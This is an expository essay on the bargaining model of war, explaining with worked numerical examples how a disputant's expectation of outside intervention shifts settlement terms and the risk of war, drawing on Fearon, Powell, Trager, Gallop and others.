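# How expected outside intervention changes bargaining between two disputants

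## Two disputants, a costly fight and an outside power

Political scientists use the bargaining model of war to analyse disputes. The model treats two parties who want the same thing, such as a strip of territory, as negotiators who can each choose to fight instead. What a party expects to get by fighting determines the least it will accept in a deal. If an outside power might join the fight, both parties must account for that when they estimate what fighting would get them, so the outsider can alter the terms of a settlement without sending soldiers.

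The intervener (C) is an outside power that would help one disputant, the protected side (B), against the other, the challenger (A). In Korea in 1950, the North was the challenger, the South the protected side and the United States the intervener.

Two AI agents could be in the same position. AI agents are AI systems that pursue goals by acting over many steps, with tools, for themselves or for an owner. Two of them may contest money, computing power or access to a network while a government, a court or another AI system is ready to intervene. The model requires only two parties, something to divide and a costly way to settle the matter without agreement, so the parties need not be states.

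### What a fight wastes

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why parties who think ahead ever go to war. Whatever division a war ends in, the two sides could have agreed on it beforehand and kept what the fighting destroyed. An explanation of war between rational parties therefore has to show what stopped them from doing so, and Fearon argued that several familiar explanations don't. No world government forbids states to fight, and a state may expect to gain more from a war than it loses, but neither fact explains why the two sides found no deal that was better for both.

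To see why such a deal should exist, suppose the disputed good has size 1. Under a deal, A receives a share x and B receives 1 − x. If they fight, A wins the whole good with probability p and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs A cA and B cB, both measured as shares of the good, so a fight is worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B on average.

A prefers a peaceful division to a fight whenever x is larger than p − cA. B prefers it whenever 1 − x is larger than 1 − p − cB, that is, whenever x is smaller than p + cB. Both are therefore better off with any division that gives A between p − cA and p + cB than with fighting, and these divisions make up the bargaining range. The width of the range is cA + cB, the total that fighting would waste, so the range cannot be empty as long as both cA and cB are positive.

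If p = 0.6 and cA = cB = 0.1, a fight is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, and the remaining 0.2 is lost to both. The bargaining range for A's share runs from 0.5 to 0.7. Where they settle in that range depends on their bargaining power. If A can make a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, it can get about 0.7, but if B can make the only offer, A will get little more than 0.5.

Each party's cost of fighting is the damage from a fight relative to the value that the party places on the good. A state that cares little about an island therefore has a high cost of fighting for it, even if few of its soldiers would die. The same cost of 0.1 could describe a skirmish over something minor or a terrible war over something vital.

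Fearon's result rests on three assumptions, which he thought undemanding. There must be some true probability that A would win, even if neither side knows it. Neither party can prefer an even chance of all or nothing to a certain half. (If they dislike risk, the bargaining range gets wider.) And the good must be divisible, or the parties must be able to make up the difference with money or concessions on other matters.

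### Why they fight anyway

If the range always exists, something must keep the disputants from settling inside it. Fearon thought two mechanisms could prevent such a settlement between rational parties.

One is private information together with a reason to lie about it. Suppose that A knows everything in the base example except B's cost of fighting, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If A demands 0.6, B will accept whatever its cost. If A demands 0.65, B will accept only if its cost is above 0.05, which has a 75 percent chance. Otherwise B fights, and A gets 0.5 on average. The expected value to A of demanding 0.65 is therefore 0.6125, which is more than the safe demand gives, and no other demand does better. So a rational A runs a 25 percent risk of a war that neither side wants. Fearon proved a more general version, in which some risk of war remains for a broad class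 of beliefs about B's cost, provided that A's own cost of fighting is small enough.

A cannot find out whether B dreads fighting just by asking, because a B that dreads fighting would gain by denying it, and A knows this. In Fearon's model, announcements that carry no penalty if false change neither A's demand nor the risk of war, at least as long as A does not choose its demands at random. B can make itself believed only by doing something that a bluffer would be reluctant to do. Fearon's examples are building weapons, mobilising troops, supporting troops in a foreign country, signing an alliance treaty and making public threats that would embarrass a leader at home if they proved empty. Such signals do not remove the danger of war altogether, and some add to it, since running a real risk of war may be what makes the signal convincing.

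Disputants can also have private information about their strength. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.6 while B puts A's chance at 0.35, A will insist on at least 0.5 and B will concede at most 0.45, so no division satisfies both. Fearon included third states' intentions among the private facts that can create such a gap, since a government often knows better than its adversary what its own ally will fight for.

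His main illustration of the gap, though, is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how far its own army had improved, but it could not use this knowledge in negotiations. The Russians would have had no reason to believe boasts about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

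The other mechanism is the inability to commit to a deal. Even when both sides are fully informed, they may fight because one of them will later have a reason to break the agreement and nobody can enforce it.

This can happen when power shifts. Suppose the good yields the same benefit every year, and each side values next year's benefit at nine tenths of this year's. If one year's benefit is worth 1, the whole stream is worth 10. War costs each side 1, a tenth of the stream. A's chance of winning is 0.6 now but will be 0.9 from next year.

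- If B fights now, it can expect 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3.
- If B waits, A will from next year accept no less than war would then bring it, 0.8 of each year's benefit. That leaves B at most 0.2 a year, worth 1.8 today. Even if A hands over everything this year, B's total comes to only 2.8.

So B attacks, even though both sides would do better with a permanent 60–40 division. That division would give A 6 and B 4, while war gives A 5 and B 3. A would willingly promise such a division today, but B knows that A would have no reason to keep the promise next year.

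Fearon described two further situations of this kind. In one, attacking first improves the odds of winning. If A would win with probability 0.65 by striking first and 0.55 if B struck first, the range of divisions that neither side is tempted to break shrinks to those giving A between 0.55 and 0.65 of the good. Once the gap between the two probabilities exceeds 0.2, the sum of the costs, every division tempts at least one side to attack. In the other, holding the good makes a side stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands that Stalin wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use the advantage to press for more.

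Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), argued that a large and rapid shift in power underlies all of these cases. Under his condition, bargaining fails when the growth in what the rising side could secure by force, with next year's figure discounted, is larger than the surplus that peace would save. In the example above, A could secure 5 by fighting now and 8 by fighting next year, so the growth is 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2, while the surplus is 10 − (5 + 3) = 2. An outside power that both sides expect to arrive or leave next year could produce such a shift even if neither disputant adds any soldiers.

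Disputants cannot divide some goods, such as a throne or a holy site. Fearon accepted that indivisibility could in principle explain a war, but he doubted that it often does, because states can pay each other, trade one issue against another or take turns. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

Powell went further and denied that indivisibility is a separate explanation of war. Suppose that the good in the base example must go whole to one side. War still gives A an expected 0.5 and B an expected 0.3. A lottery that awards the good to A with probability 0.6 gives them an expected 0.6 and 0.4, so both should prefer the lottery. But if B loses the draw, it gets nothing, and it could still get an expected 0.3 by fighting. Powell compared this with two firms that would both save money by taking a contract dispute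 to arbitration instead of to court. Arbitration helps them only if it binds the loser. He therefore treated indivisibility as another commitment problem, which leaves "two, not three" rational explanations of war.

Powell also thought that scholars had relied too heavily on private information to explain war. Seventy of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, by which time the fighters usually know each other's strength and resolve quite well. Private information also does not explain Britain's decision to fight in 1939 well. If ignorance alone had caused that war, better knowledge of Hitler's aims should have led to a settlement, but the British government became more willing to fight as it learned what he wanted. Powell did not deny that uncertainty mattered in the 1930s, but he objected to the standard models' assumption that a fully informed state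 would always rather satisfy its adversary with concessions than fight.

### The outside party

Fearon compared states that fear a surprise attack to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, but who cannot trust each other without a sheriff. An outside power can fill that role by holding both sides to a bargain. It can also take a side, which raises both of Fearon's problems, because A and B may hold different beliefs about what C will do, and C may later have reasons to break its own promise.

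Intervention in this second sense covers any act by an outsider that makes a fight go better for one disputant or worse for the other. Troops and arms for B lower A's chance of winning, p. Money for B can do the same, or can reduce B's cost of fighting. Sanctions on A raise A's cost, cA. If C imposes a settlement, C chooses the outcome instead of the winner, so what matters to A is the share C would allow it.

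For civil wars, Karlén's *Historical trends in external support in civil wars* uses a narrower definition. External support means that one or more foreign governments act in favour of either the government or the opposition, by sending personnel to take part or by supplying intelligence, logistics, money, sanctuary or training. The definition excludes mediation and peacekeeping.

In the model, a partisan changes the bargaining range, while a pure mediator leaves p, cA and cB, and therefore the range, unchanged. A mediator may carry information between the disputants or help them find a division inside the range. Regan and Aydin (2005), in *Diplomacy and Other Forms of Intervention in Civil Wars*, accordingly treat mediation as the key to solving the strategic problems that warring parties face. Outsiders often act as both mediator and partisan, as when a great power hosts the talks while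 arming one side. The disputants will then judge its proposals by what they expect it to do if the talks collapse.

C practises extended deterrence when it tries to discourage A from attacking B by threatening in advance to defend B. In direct deterrence, a state tries to discourage an attack on itself. The Wikipedia entry *Deterrence theory* summarises the political scientist Paul Huth's further distinction between general and immediate deterrence. General deterrence is a standing policy meant to keep threats from arising, such as a peacetime defence treaty. Immediate deterrence responds to a particular, pressing threat, as when a patron warns a state whose troops are gathering on its client's border.

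According to Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2024), general deterrence has already failed by the time a crisis erupts, and what remains is to try to make the adversary back down. A study of crises alone will therefore miss every challenger whom the standing policy deterred.

Even within crises, cases are hard to classify. Fearon (2002) recounts a dispute among scholars who accepted the same definition of extended immediate deterrence. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett found 58 crises that fit it, but Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed the list and judged that only 10 of those did.

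Outsiders take sides often enough that disputants need to consider them. Karlén notes that most civil wars attract some external support. In *When and Whom to Join*, Joyce, Ghosn and Bayer (2013) studied disputes between states from 1816 to 2001 and found that major powers and the disputants' neighbours did most of the joining.

A challenger cannot infer how likely intervention is in its own dispute from a record of past joining, because the record covers only conflicts that broke out. Where A was nearly sure that C would come, A may have settled or never made a demand, and such cases are missing from the record. The bargaining range shifts with q, the disputants' estimate, before any fighting, of the probability that C will join, and q can be high in a dispute that never becomes a war.

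## How expected intervention moves the bargaining range

Suppose A and B agree that C will join with probability q, and that the only effect of C's joining would be to lower A's chance of winning from p to p − d. A's overall chance of winning is then p − qd, and the bargaining range runs from p − qd − cA to p − qd + cB. Both ends have moved down by qd, but the width is still cA + cB because C's joining wouldn't change how much the fight would waste.

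In the base example, p is 0.6 and each side's cost is 0.1. Let q = 0.5 and d = 0.4, so A wins with probability 0.6 if C stays out and 0.2 if C joins.

| | No intervention expected | q = 0.5, d = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| A's chance of winning | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Value of a fight to A | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Value of a fight to B | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Bargaining range for A's share | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.5 |

If the parties care only about averages, only the product qd matters. A weak ally who is certain to come and would lower A's chance of winning by 0.2 gives B the same terms as a strong ally who has a 50% chance of coming and would lower it by 0.4.

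### One shift, two effects

The shift can calm a dispute or start one, depending on what each side already holds. Suppose A holds 0.4 of the good. If nobody expects C to intervene, a fight is worth 0.5 to A, so A will fight unless B concedes at least 0.1. If both sides expect C to intervene with probability 0.5, a fight is worth only 0.3 to A. A would then do worse by fighting than by keeping its 0.4, so the expected intervention deters it.

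Suppose A holds 0.6 and B holds 0.4. Without C, A's share is safe because B could expect only 0.3 from fighting. If B expects C to intervene, fighting is worth 0.5 to B. B then has a reason to demand a larger share, and A will have to give up at least 0.1 to satisfy it.

If C would help B no matter who starts the fight, C cannot deter A without also encouraging B to demand more. In this example, every share between 0.3 and 0.5 becomes safe from A, and every share between 0.5 and 0.7 becomes open to challenge by B. If C would come only when A attacked first, it could deter A without encouraging new demands, because B would gain nothing by starting a fight. A smaller shift also unsettles fewer shares. If qd is 0.1, the range runs from 0.4 to 0.6, and any share between 0.5 and 0.6 is stable with or without C.

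B may still have to make concessions even when C is certain to join. If q = 1, A's chance of winning is 0.2 and the bargaining range runs from 0.1 to 0.3. If B holds the whole good at the start, A has nothing but can expect 0.1 from a fight. B does better to give A a small share than to fight, even with C's help. In this example, A would lose its threat to fight only if qd reached 0.5.

Yuen (2009), in *Target Concessions in the Shadow of Intervention*, made this argument with a formal model. It showed that the target of a demand may still concede when intervention is certain, because the third party has deterred the challenger from asking for more, so the target loses less by conceding than by fighting. A concession by B is therefore poor evidence that B doubts its protector. Scholars had usually blamed unreliable helpers when states conceded despite offers of help, while others had predicted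 emboldening, in which the protected side demands more or concedes less because it expects help. Yuen accepted that both happen.

The 1939 talks between the Soviet Union and Finland show how hard it is to isolate this effect in a real case. Sechser notes in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* that a war with Finland risked bringing in Britain, France or the United States, and that Stalin softened his demands at several points. But Stalin also wanted to avoid a distraction while he prepared for a larger war in Europe, so fear of intervention cannot explain all of the softening. The softened demands were still too much for the Finns, and the Soviet Union attacked on 30 November.

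### Why the risk of war may stay the same

When neither side has private information, the two sides settle and C affects only the terms. To see how C affects the risk of war, we return to the earlier example, in which only B knows its own cost of fighting, and assume that A considers every cost between 0 and K equally likely. A makes one take-it-or-leave-it demand, and if B refuses, they fight.

A demands p − qd + m, where m is the amount A asks for beyond its chance of winning.

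- B refuses if its cost of fighting is below m, which has probability m/K.
- If B accepts, A gets p − qd + m. If B refuses, A gets p − qd − cA on average.
- A's expected result is therefore p − qd + m − m(m + cA)/K.
- This is largest when m = (K − cA)/2.

The probability of war is m/K, which comes to 1/2 − cA/(2K). Neither p nor qd appears in it. (The formula assumes that K is larger than cA. If it isn't, A demands only what every possible B would accept, and there is no war.)

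In the earlier example, with K = 0.2 and cA = 0.1, A demanded 0.65 and the risk of war was 25 percent. If both sides expect C to intervene, with q = 0.5 and d = 0.4, A demands 0.45. B still refuses if its cost is below 0.05, so the risk of war remains 25 percent, but A's expected result falls from 0.6125 to 0.4125.

The reason is that B's greater readiness to fight and A's greater caution cancel out. For any given cost of fighting, B now insists on 0.2 more, and A, knowing this, asks for 0.2 less. When A considers asking for slightly more, it weighs the larger share against the chance of losing the deal and having to fight. A's share in a deal and its expected payoff from fighting have both fallen by 0.2, so the difference between them, which is what A would lose, is unchanged. Fearon had already shown that the odds of victory do not affect the risk of war in this kind of model, a result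 that political scientists call neutrality. Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2019), in *Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization*, count Cetinyan (2002) among those who apply similar reasoning to governments and minorities.

Neutrality depends on A knowing what B expects. If only B expected C, A would go on demanding 0.65, and every B would refuse.

The result also concerns what happens after one side has made a demand, so it is compatible with deterrence. When only B knows its cost of fighting, expected intervention lowers the risk of war from one of the two starting points and raises it from the other. If A holds 0.4 and nobody expects C to intervene, A demands 0.65 and runs a 25 percent risk of war. If both expect C, A has no threat worth making and the risk is zero. If A holds 0.6 and nobody expects C, neither side wants to fight over the existing division. If both expect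 C, B would rather fight than keep its 0.4 at nearly every possible cost of fighting. A then offers to keep only 0.45, but B refuses with probability 0.25, so the risk of war is the same as in the first dispute without C.

Real negotiators can make counteroffers, which the take-it-or-leave-it game does not allow. Sechser accepts that small changes in the rules can alter the results of bargaining models. *More dangerous than dyads* (Gallop 2016) cites work by Leventoğlu and Tarar in which a counteroffer from the less advantaged state helped the two sides learn about each other and avoid war. However, *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (2021) cites Fey and Kenkel for the finding that the take-it-or-leave-it game is a robust way to study crises.

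The cancelling, at least, does not depend on A making the only offer. If every proposal in a longer negotiation falls by qd, each side's gain or loss relative to war stays the same. This holds as long as the talks can end only in a deal or a fight, and the shift does not push any proposal past the point where one side gets everything.

### When the risk does change

The risk of war stays constant because C's help gives B exactly what it takes from A. To cover cases where it doesn't, let S be the share of the good that the two sides together expect to lose by fighting, excluding B's private cost. The same derivation then gives a risk of war of 1/2 − S/(2K). In the base example, S is cA, or 0.1.

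If C's help is worth 0.2 to B but A loses only 0.15 from it, S falls to 0.05 and the risk rises from 25 to 37.5 percent. If A loses 0.25, S rises to 0.15 and the risk drops to 12.5 percent. The more A would lose from a refusal, the less willing it is to risk one. One side's gain can differ from the other's loss when, for instance, someone pays a litigant's legal bills, which makes a trial better for that litigant but no worse for the opponent. Changes in the cost of war can have the same effect.

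The two sides' gains and losses may also differ in size because each side chooses how hard to fight. Suppose each side's chance of winning depends on its effort, and A's effort counts for twice as much as B's. In equilibrium, each side puts in effort worth 2/9 of the good's value and A wins two times out of three, so the fight wastes 4/9 of the value in total. If C arms B well enough to make their efforts count equally, each side puts in 1/4 and the total waste rises to 1/2, because a side fights hardest when the contest is close.

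Suppose B also bears a private cost between 0 and 0.5. The risk of war is then about 6 percent when A has the advantage and zero when the sides are equal. If C keeps intervening until B's effort counts double, the risk returns to 6 percent. Both parties are indifferent to risk, so that alone does not guarantee neutrality.

Risk aversion can also overturn this result. Suppose each side values a share of the good at its square root, so a certain half is worth 0.71 and an even chance of the whole good is worth 0.5. This time only B makes an offer, and fighting would cost B 0.1. A's cost of fighting is known only to A and can be anywhere between 0 and 0.5.

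If B would win with probability 0.2, its best demand is about 0.42 of the good, which A refuses about 7 percent of the time. If C's expected help raises B's chance to 0.3, B demands more, 0.51, but war becomes less likely because A accepts that demand whatever its cost of fighting.

Helping the disadvantaged side can make peace more secure, for two reasons. A party that expects little values any extra gain highly and will take risks to get it, and C's help makes that party less willing to take them. The help also brings the settlement closer to an equal division, where two parties who dislike risk have the most to lose by risking war.

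However, the effect depends on who makes the offer. If A makes it and C's help to B cuts A's chance from 0.3 to 0.2, this reverses the earlier example, and the risk rises from zero to about 7 percent. Once the side making the offer expects more than half of the good, the two pressures oppose each other, so the direction of the effect depends on the details.

So far B's own strength has been fixed. In a model by Meirowitz and colleagues, one side secretly decides whether to arm, and its opponent then makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Arming uses resources and improves that side's prospects in a war, but it also makes the war more destructive.

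In one model where disputants choose how much to arm, aid that reduces the damage of war whether or not the recipient has armed leads to more arming and a greater risk of fighting. Promising aid that complements the recipient's own efforts generally makes peace more likely. Most of the interventions studied changed only the terms of peace and left the expected loss from war, as calculated before the arming decision, unchanged. This result is close to neutrality, even though the disputants choose their own strength.

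Sechser reaches a different conclusion. He modifies a take-it-or-leave-it game in which the target already owns the disputed good, and finds that greater military power leads a coercer to make riskier demands, so its threats fail more often. If he is right, C's expected help should make A's demands safer as well as smaller. He also finds that threats succeed more often against targets that the coercer believes to be highly resolved, because the coercer demands less from them. In these models, A should get less when it expects C to help B. The models differ on how that expectation affects the risk of war, so theory alone cannot settle that question.

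### A great power that wants a share

So far, C has favored B in the dispute. Wolford (2022), in *Great Power Intervention and War*, considers a great power that may intervene to extract concessions from whichever side wins, and that need not care which side that is. In his model, the great power's presence makes war less attractive, both when the disputants lack information and when they cannot commit to a deal.

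Suppose, as a simplification, that A and B both know a great power will take a tenth of the good from whoever wins a fight. In the base example, a fight is now worth 0.6 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.44 to A and 0.4 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.26 to B. The bargaining range therefore widens at both ends, from 0.5–0.7 to 0.44–0.74. If the great power took the tenth only from A, just the lower end would move.

When only B knows its cost and K = 0.2, the prospect of losing a tenth raises S from 0.1 to 0.2 and cuts the risk of war from 25 percent to zero. A demands 0.64, and B accepts no matter what its cost is. Without the great power, B would have fought over such a demand at some values of its cost. This matches Wolford's finding that uninformed states become less willing to risk war, while informed states become willing to accept worse proposals.

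The same cut can solve the commitment problem in the earlier example of shifting power. There, B attacked because fighting now was worth 3 to it and waiting was worth at most 2.8. If a great power will take a tenth from any victor, the prize shrinks from 10 to 9, and fighting now is worth only 0.4 × 9 − 1 = 2.6 to B.

Waiting has meanwhile become better for B. Next year, when A's chance of winning will be 0.9, a war would bring A 0.9 × 9 − 1 = 7.1, so A could insist on 0.71 of each year's benefit, down from 0.8. That leaves B up to 0.29 a year, worth 2.61 today, plus whatever A gives it this year. B no longer has to rely on A's generosity, because A's interest in avoiding the great power's intervention limits what A can demand.

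Wolford concludes from the fuller model that a great power can keep order among others out of pure selfishness, and that a change in its capabilities can start a war between states whose own strength has not changed. In the simplified example, if the great power loses the reach to collect its tenth, B regains its reason to attack.

### An outsider with a policy of its own

In all these models, a deal has to satisfy only A and B. Gallop gives the third party a stake in the settlement and the option of starting a war over it. He assumes all three players are fully informed and can commit to any agreement, so the usual causes of war are absent. Yet for some combinations of preferences, strength and war costs, every possible settlement leaves at least one player preferring to attack another.

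His players disagree about a policy, which he represents as a point on a line. Each wants the outcome as close as possible to its own favourite point, and the winner of a war imposes its own. In one of his examples, three equally strong players, A, B and C, have favourite points at 0, 0.5 and 1. A's cost of war is 0.125 and C's is 0.1, while B's is so high that B will not join a war between the other two.

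If nobody joined in, A would rather attack B than accept any policy above 0.375, and C would rather attack A than accept any policy below 0.4, so no policy would satisfy both A and C.

Here C's willingness to help B prevents war. C would join a war between A and B, and A would do badly against both, so A will accept any policy up to 0.625. All three will then accept any policy from 0.4 to 0.625. Gallop sees this kind of deterrence in the Taiwan Strait, where China tolerates moderate policies because it does not believe that it could invade without the United States joining in.

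Deterrence can also fall short. In another example, B is three times as strong as the others and its favourite point is only 0.1 from A's. The prospect of C joining raises the highest policy that A will accept from 0.175 to 0.36, which is still below C's minimum of 0.4.

Gallop's result differs from the others because he assumes that the players bargain over a shared policy rather than a good they can divide. This distinction doesn't matter with two players, since moving the policy towards one of them is like giving that player a larger share, but with three players a single point on the line has to satisfy everyone. Gallop reports that if the three were dividing a good, with full information and no commitment problems, there would always be some division that all three preferred to war.

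Money could have the same effect in the first example, even without C's deterrent threat. A and C are only 0.025 apart there, and B, which war would ruin, could easily afford to compensate both. Gallop's model excludes such payments, so its conclusion applies best to disputes where the parties cannot trade the policy for anything else.

Gallop solved the model for 6,888,000 combinations of preferences, strength and costs, and 75,051 of them, about 1 percent, ended in war. War was more common when the players' favourite policies were further apart. The 1 percent figure depends on the values he chose, so it is not an estimate of how often real disputes lack a settlement.

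He also cites data in which about 15 percent of disputes between states became wars when more than two states took part, compared with 2 percent when only two did. That gap fits his argument, but it would also appear if outsiders tended to join the disputes that were already the most dangerous.

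## When a promise to intervene is believed

So far q has been a number on which A and B happen to agree. To estimate it, they have to work out what C would want to do once a fight had begun. C joins if

d·v + a ≥ k

where v is what C gains if B rather than A prevails, a is the price C pays for breaking its word, and k is C's cost of fighting. C's help lowers A's chance of winning by d, so joining is worth d·v to C on average. If C has promised nothing, a is zero.

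Let d = 0.4 and v = 0.5, so that joining is worth 0.2 to C. A and B do not know k and consider every value between 0 and 0.5 equally likely. Without a promise, C joins if k is at most 0.2, so q is 0.4 and the bargaining range in the base example runs from 0.34 to 0.54. If C has promised to join, and breaking the promise would lower its payoff by 0.05, it joins if k is at most 0.25, which raises q to 0.5 and moves the range to 0.3–0.5.

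The promise changes C's decision only if k is between 0.2 and 0.25. In four fifths of the cases where C keeps its promise, it would have fought anyway. Half the time, C breaks the promise and loses the 0.05.

The rule also makes C's strength matter more than it did when q was fixed, because a weaker ally has less reason to join as well as less effect if it does. If d is only 0.2, joining is worth 0.1 to C, and q without a promise drops to 0.2. The range then moves by 0.04 instead of 0.16.

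Neither d·v nor k depends on who attacked first, so a C that cares only about who prevails will help B even if B started the fight. In *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States*, Trager (2015) concludes that in a model of a single crisis, where war ends in outright victory or defeat, C cannot credibly make its promise to defend B conditional on B being the victim. C needs another reason to make the distinction, such as a concern for what observers will conclude if others ignore its warnings.

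A treaty that covers only attacks on B can provide that reason through a. In the example, q is then 0.5 if A attacks and 0.4 if B attacks. A will not attack if it has at least 0.3 of the good, the same threshold as under the unconditional promise. B will not attack if A has at most 0.54, the same threshold as with no promise.

### Tied hands and sunk costs

A statement of support from C, on its own, is no more believable than B's claims to be ready to fight, because C would make the same statement even if it planned to stay out.

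Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make a promise to intervene believable. They can tie their hands, which means arranging to suffer later if they back down, or sink costs, which means spending something now that they will not get back.

Tying hands works by raising a, the penalty for breaking a promise. If C's losses from fighting, k, are 0.4, it will not fight for a gain of 0.2 alone, but it will if breaking its word would bring a penalty of at least 0.2. A public pledge can raise a if voters punish leaders who break one, as survey experiments suggest they do. This does not necessarily make democracies more reliable allies. IGCC's *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners* attributes reliability to the strategic situation and to allies' opportunities to renege.

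Sunk costs do not affect C's decision whether to fight, because the money is gone either way. Spending it can only inform A about C's intentions, and only if a C that would abandon B would not find the expense worthwhile.

Suppose B holds the whole good, and A will attack unless it believes that C would fight. C's cost of fighting is 0.15. C may care a lot about B (v = 0.5), in which case it would fight, or only a little (v = 0.2), in which case it would not. Preventing the attack is worth 0.25 to C if it cares a lot and 0.12 if it cares only a little. If C spends 0.2 on bases in B's territory, A can conclude that C cares enough to fight.

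Spending is much worse at showing that C's losses from fighting would be low. Suppose v is known to be 0.5, but k may be 0.1 or 0.4. If B were attacked, the C with the low k would lose 0.2, since it would join and probably win, while the other C would lose 0.3, since it would stand aside and B would probably lose. The C that would not fight therefore gains more from deterring an attack, and will match any spending that the willing C finds worthwhile.

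In Fearon's model, leaders do not bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. A leader with tied hands pays only if someone tests the commitment, while bases cost money even if nobody ever attacks. But if a test does come, the leader with tied hands cannot easily back down. (Troops stationed abroad may do some of both, since they cost money in peacetime and their deaths would make it hard to stay out.)

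Alliances also have peacetime costs, such as the loss of some freedom in foreign policy. Morrow (1994), in *Alliances, Credibility, and Peacetime Costs*, treated these costs as a signal of the allies' intentions and argued that allies who coordinate their forces in peacetime also fight better together. Better coordination raises d. If joint planning raised d from 0.4 to 0.5 in the example, q would rise to 0.5 even without a penalty for breaking the promise. The range would move by 0.25, compared with 0.2 with the penalty, because C's help would also be worth more.

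Smith (1995), in *Alliance Formation and War*, used reliability to explain both which alliances states form and which ones challengers attack. A state gains little from a treaty that nobody expects its ally to honour, and a challenger would rather attack a state whose ally will stay out of the war. But *International reputation and alliance portfolios* points out that states also form alliances with unreliable partners, so reliability cannot be the only reason for signing. Long, in *A Winning Proposition?*, argues that whether states honour an alliance depends on what has changed since they signed it. In the rule, v may have fallen or k may have risen by the time A attacks.

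### Promises made in private

Trager describes a way for C to make a believable promise privately and without sacrificing anything. The promise can be believed because C's support changes what B does.

In his game, C first states whether it would fight for B. B then makes a demand of A. If A refuses, B decides whether to fight, and if B fights, C decides whether to join. The following numbers satisfy his conditions.

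- B holds 0.7 of the good. It would win a fight with probability 0.3 alone and 0.75 with C's help, and fighting would cost it 0.01.
- A is equally likely to be resolute, with a cost of fighting of 0.01, or reluctant, with a cost of 0.25.
- C values B's share exactly as B does. Its own cost of fighting is either 0.2, in which case it would join, or 0.9, in which case it would not.

If B knows that C will stay out, B cannot credibly threaten to fight, so it keeps its 0.7. If B is sure that C will intervene, it does better to demand everything than to demand 0.76, which even a resolute A would concede. Faced with the larger demand, A gives in if it is reluctant to fight and refuses if it is resolute, so the risk of war is 50 percent.

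If C, the outside party, would not fight, it gets a payoff of 0.7 by saying so. If it falsely promises to support B, then B gets everything half the time and fights alone the other half, which gives C 0.65 on average, so C tells the truth. If C would fight, it expects 0.775 from promising support, so it tells the truth in that case too. Both A and B can therefore believe C, even though sending a message doesn't itself reduce C's payoff, because a false promise might lead B into a war it would probably lose.

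A can learn of the promise without hearing it. In an extension of the model, C speaks privately to B, and A infers what C said from the size of B's demand.

Now suppose C is so strong that B would win with probability 0.98 if C joined. B's best demand is then 0.99, which even a resolute A accepts. Because this demand carries no risk of war, C no longer has a reason to be honest. A C that would never fight can get 0.99 instead of 0.7 by claiming that it would, so A and B can no longer learn anything from what C says. Trager concludes that an increase in C's power can make war more likely by making credible signalling impossible.

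The signal also depends on how likely A is to be resolute. With C's strength back at its original level, it works only if that probability is between about 43 and 67 percent. Below that range C is too tempted to bluff, and above it even a C that would fight prefers not to encourage B. C would also lose little by bluffing if B could do well enough alone. And as in every model where messages don't directly affect payoffs, there is another equilibrium in which everyone ignores them.

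Trager's historical evidence comes mainly from the diplomacy of 1938 and 1939. British planners worried that a pact with Poland would make the Poles unwilling to compromise and start a war before Britain was ready. Hitler made the reverse inference in mid-August 1939, arguing that Britain would not defend Poland because the Poles would have been "cockier" if Britain were truly behind them.

Hitler reasoned much as Trager's model predicts, but he wrongly concluded that Britain would not fight. Britain declared war on 3 September 1939. It had committed itself to Poland's independence but not to all of its territory, and Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, had urged the Poles to keep negotiating. This pressure on Poland, meant to avoid a war, made Britain's commitment look weaker than it was. Trager acknowledges that officials also weighed other evidence. Hitler, for example, noticed that Britain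 had refused Poland a loan. Trager also acknowledges that nobody had yet tested the model's central predictions statistically.

### When the prize attracts the protector

If the disputed good is an oil field that C also depends on, a more valuable field gives A more reason to attack and C more reason to defend it. Battiston, Bizzarri and Franceschin (2025), in *Third-party interest, resource value, and the likelihood of conflict*, work out which effect is larger.

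In the simplified model, A either attacks or does not, and C then decides whether to intervene. If C intervenes, A is certain to lose, so d is A's chance of winning without C. A and C both value the resource at v. C therefore intervenes if d·v is more than C's cost, while A wants to attack if C will stay out and d·v is more than A's cost. Each cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum M, and everyone knows both costs before A moves.

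The probability of war is then (d·v/M)(1 − d·v/M). If d·v is a tenth of M, the probability is 9 percent, because C would rarely intervene but A rarely finds the resource worth a fight. The probability peaks at 25 percent when d·v is half of M. It falls back to 9 percent when d·v is nine tenths of M, because C would nearly always intervene. There is no war once d·v reaches M.

In the full model, B can use its wealth to arm itself, so C has less reason to help B and may side with A instead. War still becomes less likely when the resource is highly valuable, as long as C's stake in it grows faster than B's relative strength. Battiston and colleagues cite suggestive evidence of this pattern among countries in the United States' sphere of influence.

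Because B cannot make an offer in this model, the result is most useful for disputes where something already prevents a deal. In those disputes, it identifies the prizes for which C's protection is least likely to be enough.

C can also choose how much to help. Suppose that C loses 0.625 × d² by lowering A's chance by d. C's best choice of d is then 0.4 if v is 0.5, and 0.2 if v is 0.25. When C cares less, it still intervenes but helps less, so A has to forecast the size of the intervention as well as its likelihood.

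In *War and Peace*, Chang, Potter and Sanders (2007) let C choose how much support to give in a contest over territory. They found that, other things being equal, it costs C more to help an ally deter an attack than to help an ally take disputed territory by attacking. When C chooses its support optimally, it may make peace, break it or do neither, depending on its stakes in each side.

### How often allies keep their word

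Scholars have tried to measure the reliability of alliances by counting how often allies kept their promises in wars where the alliance applied. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm 2023) reports that two early studies put the rate at only 27 and 23 percent.

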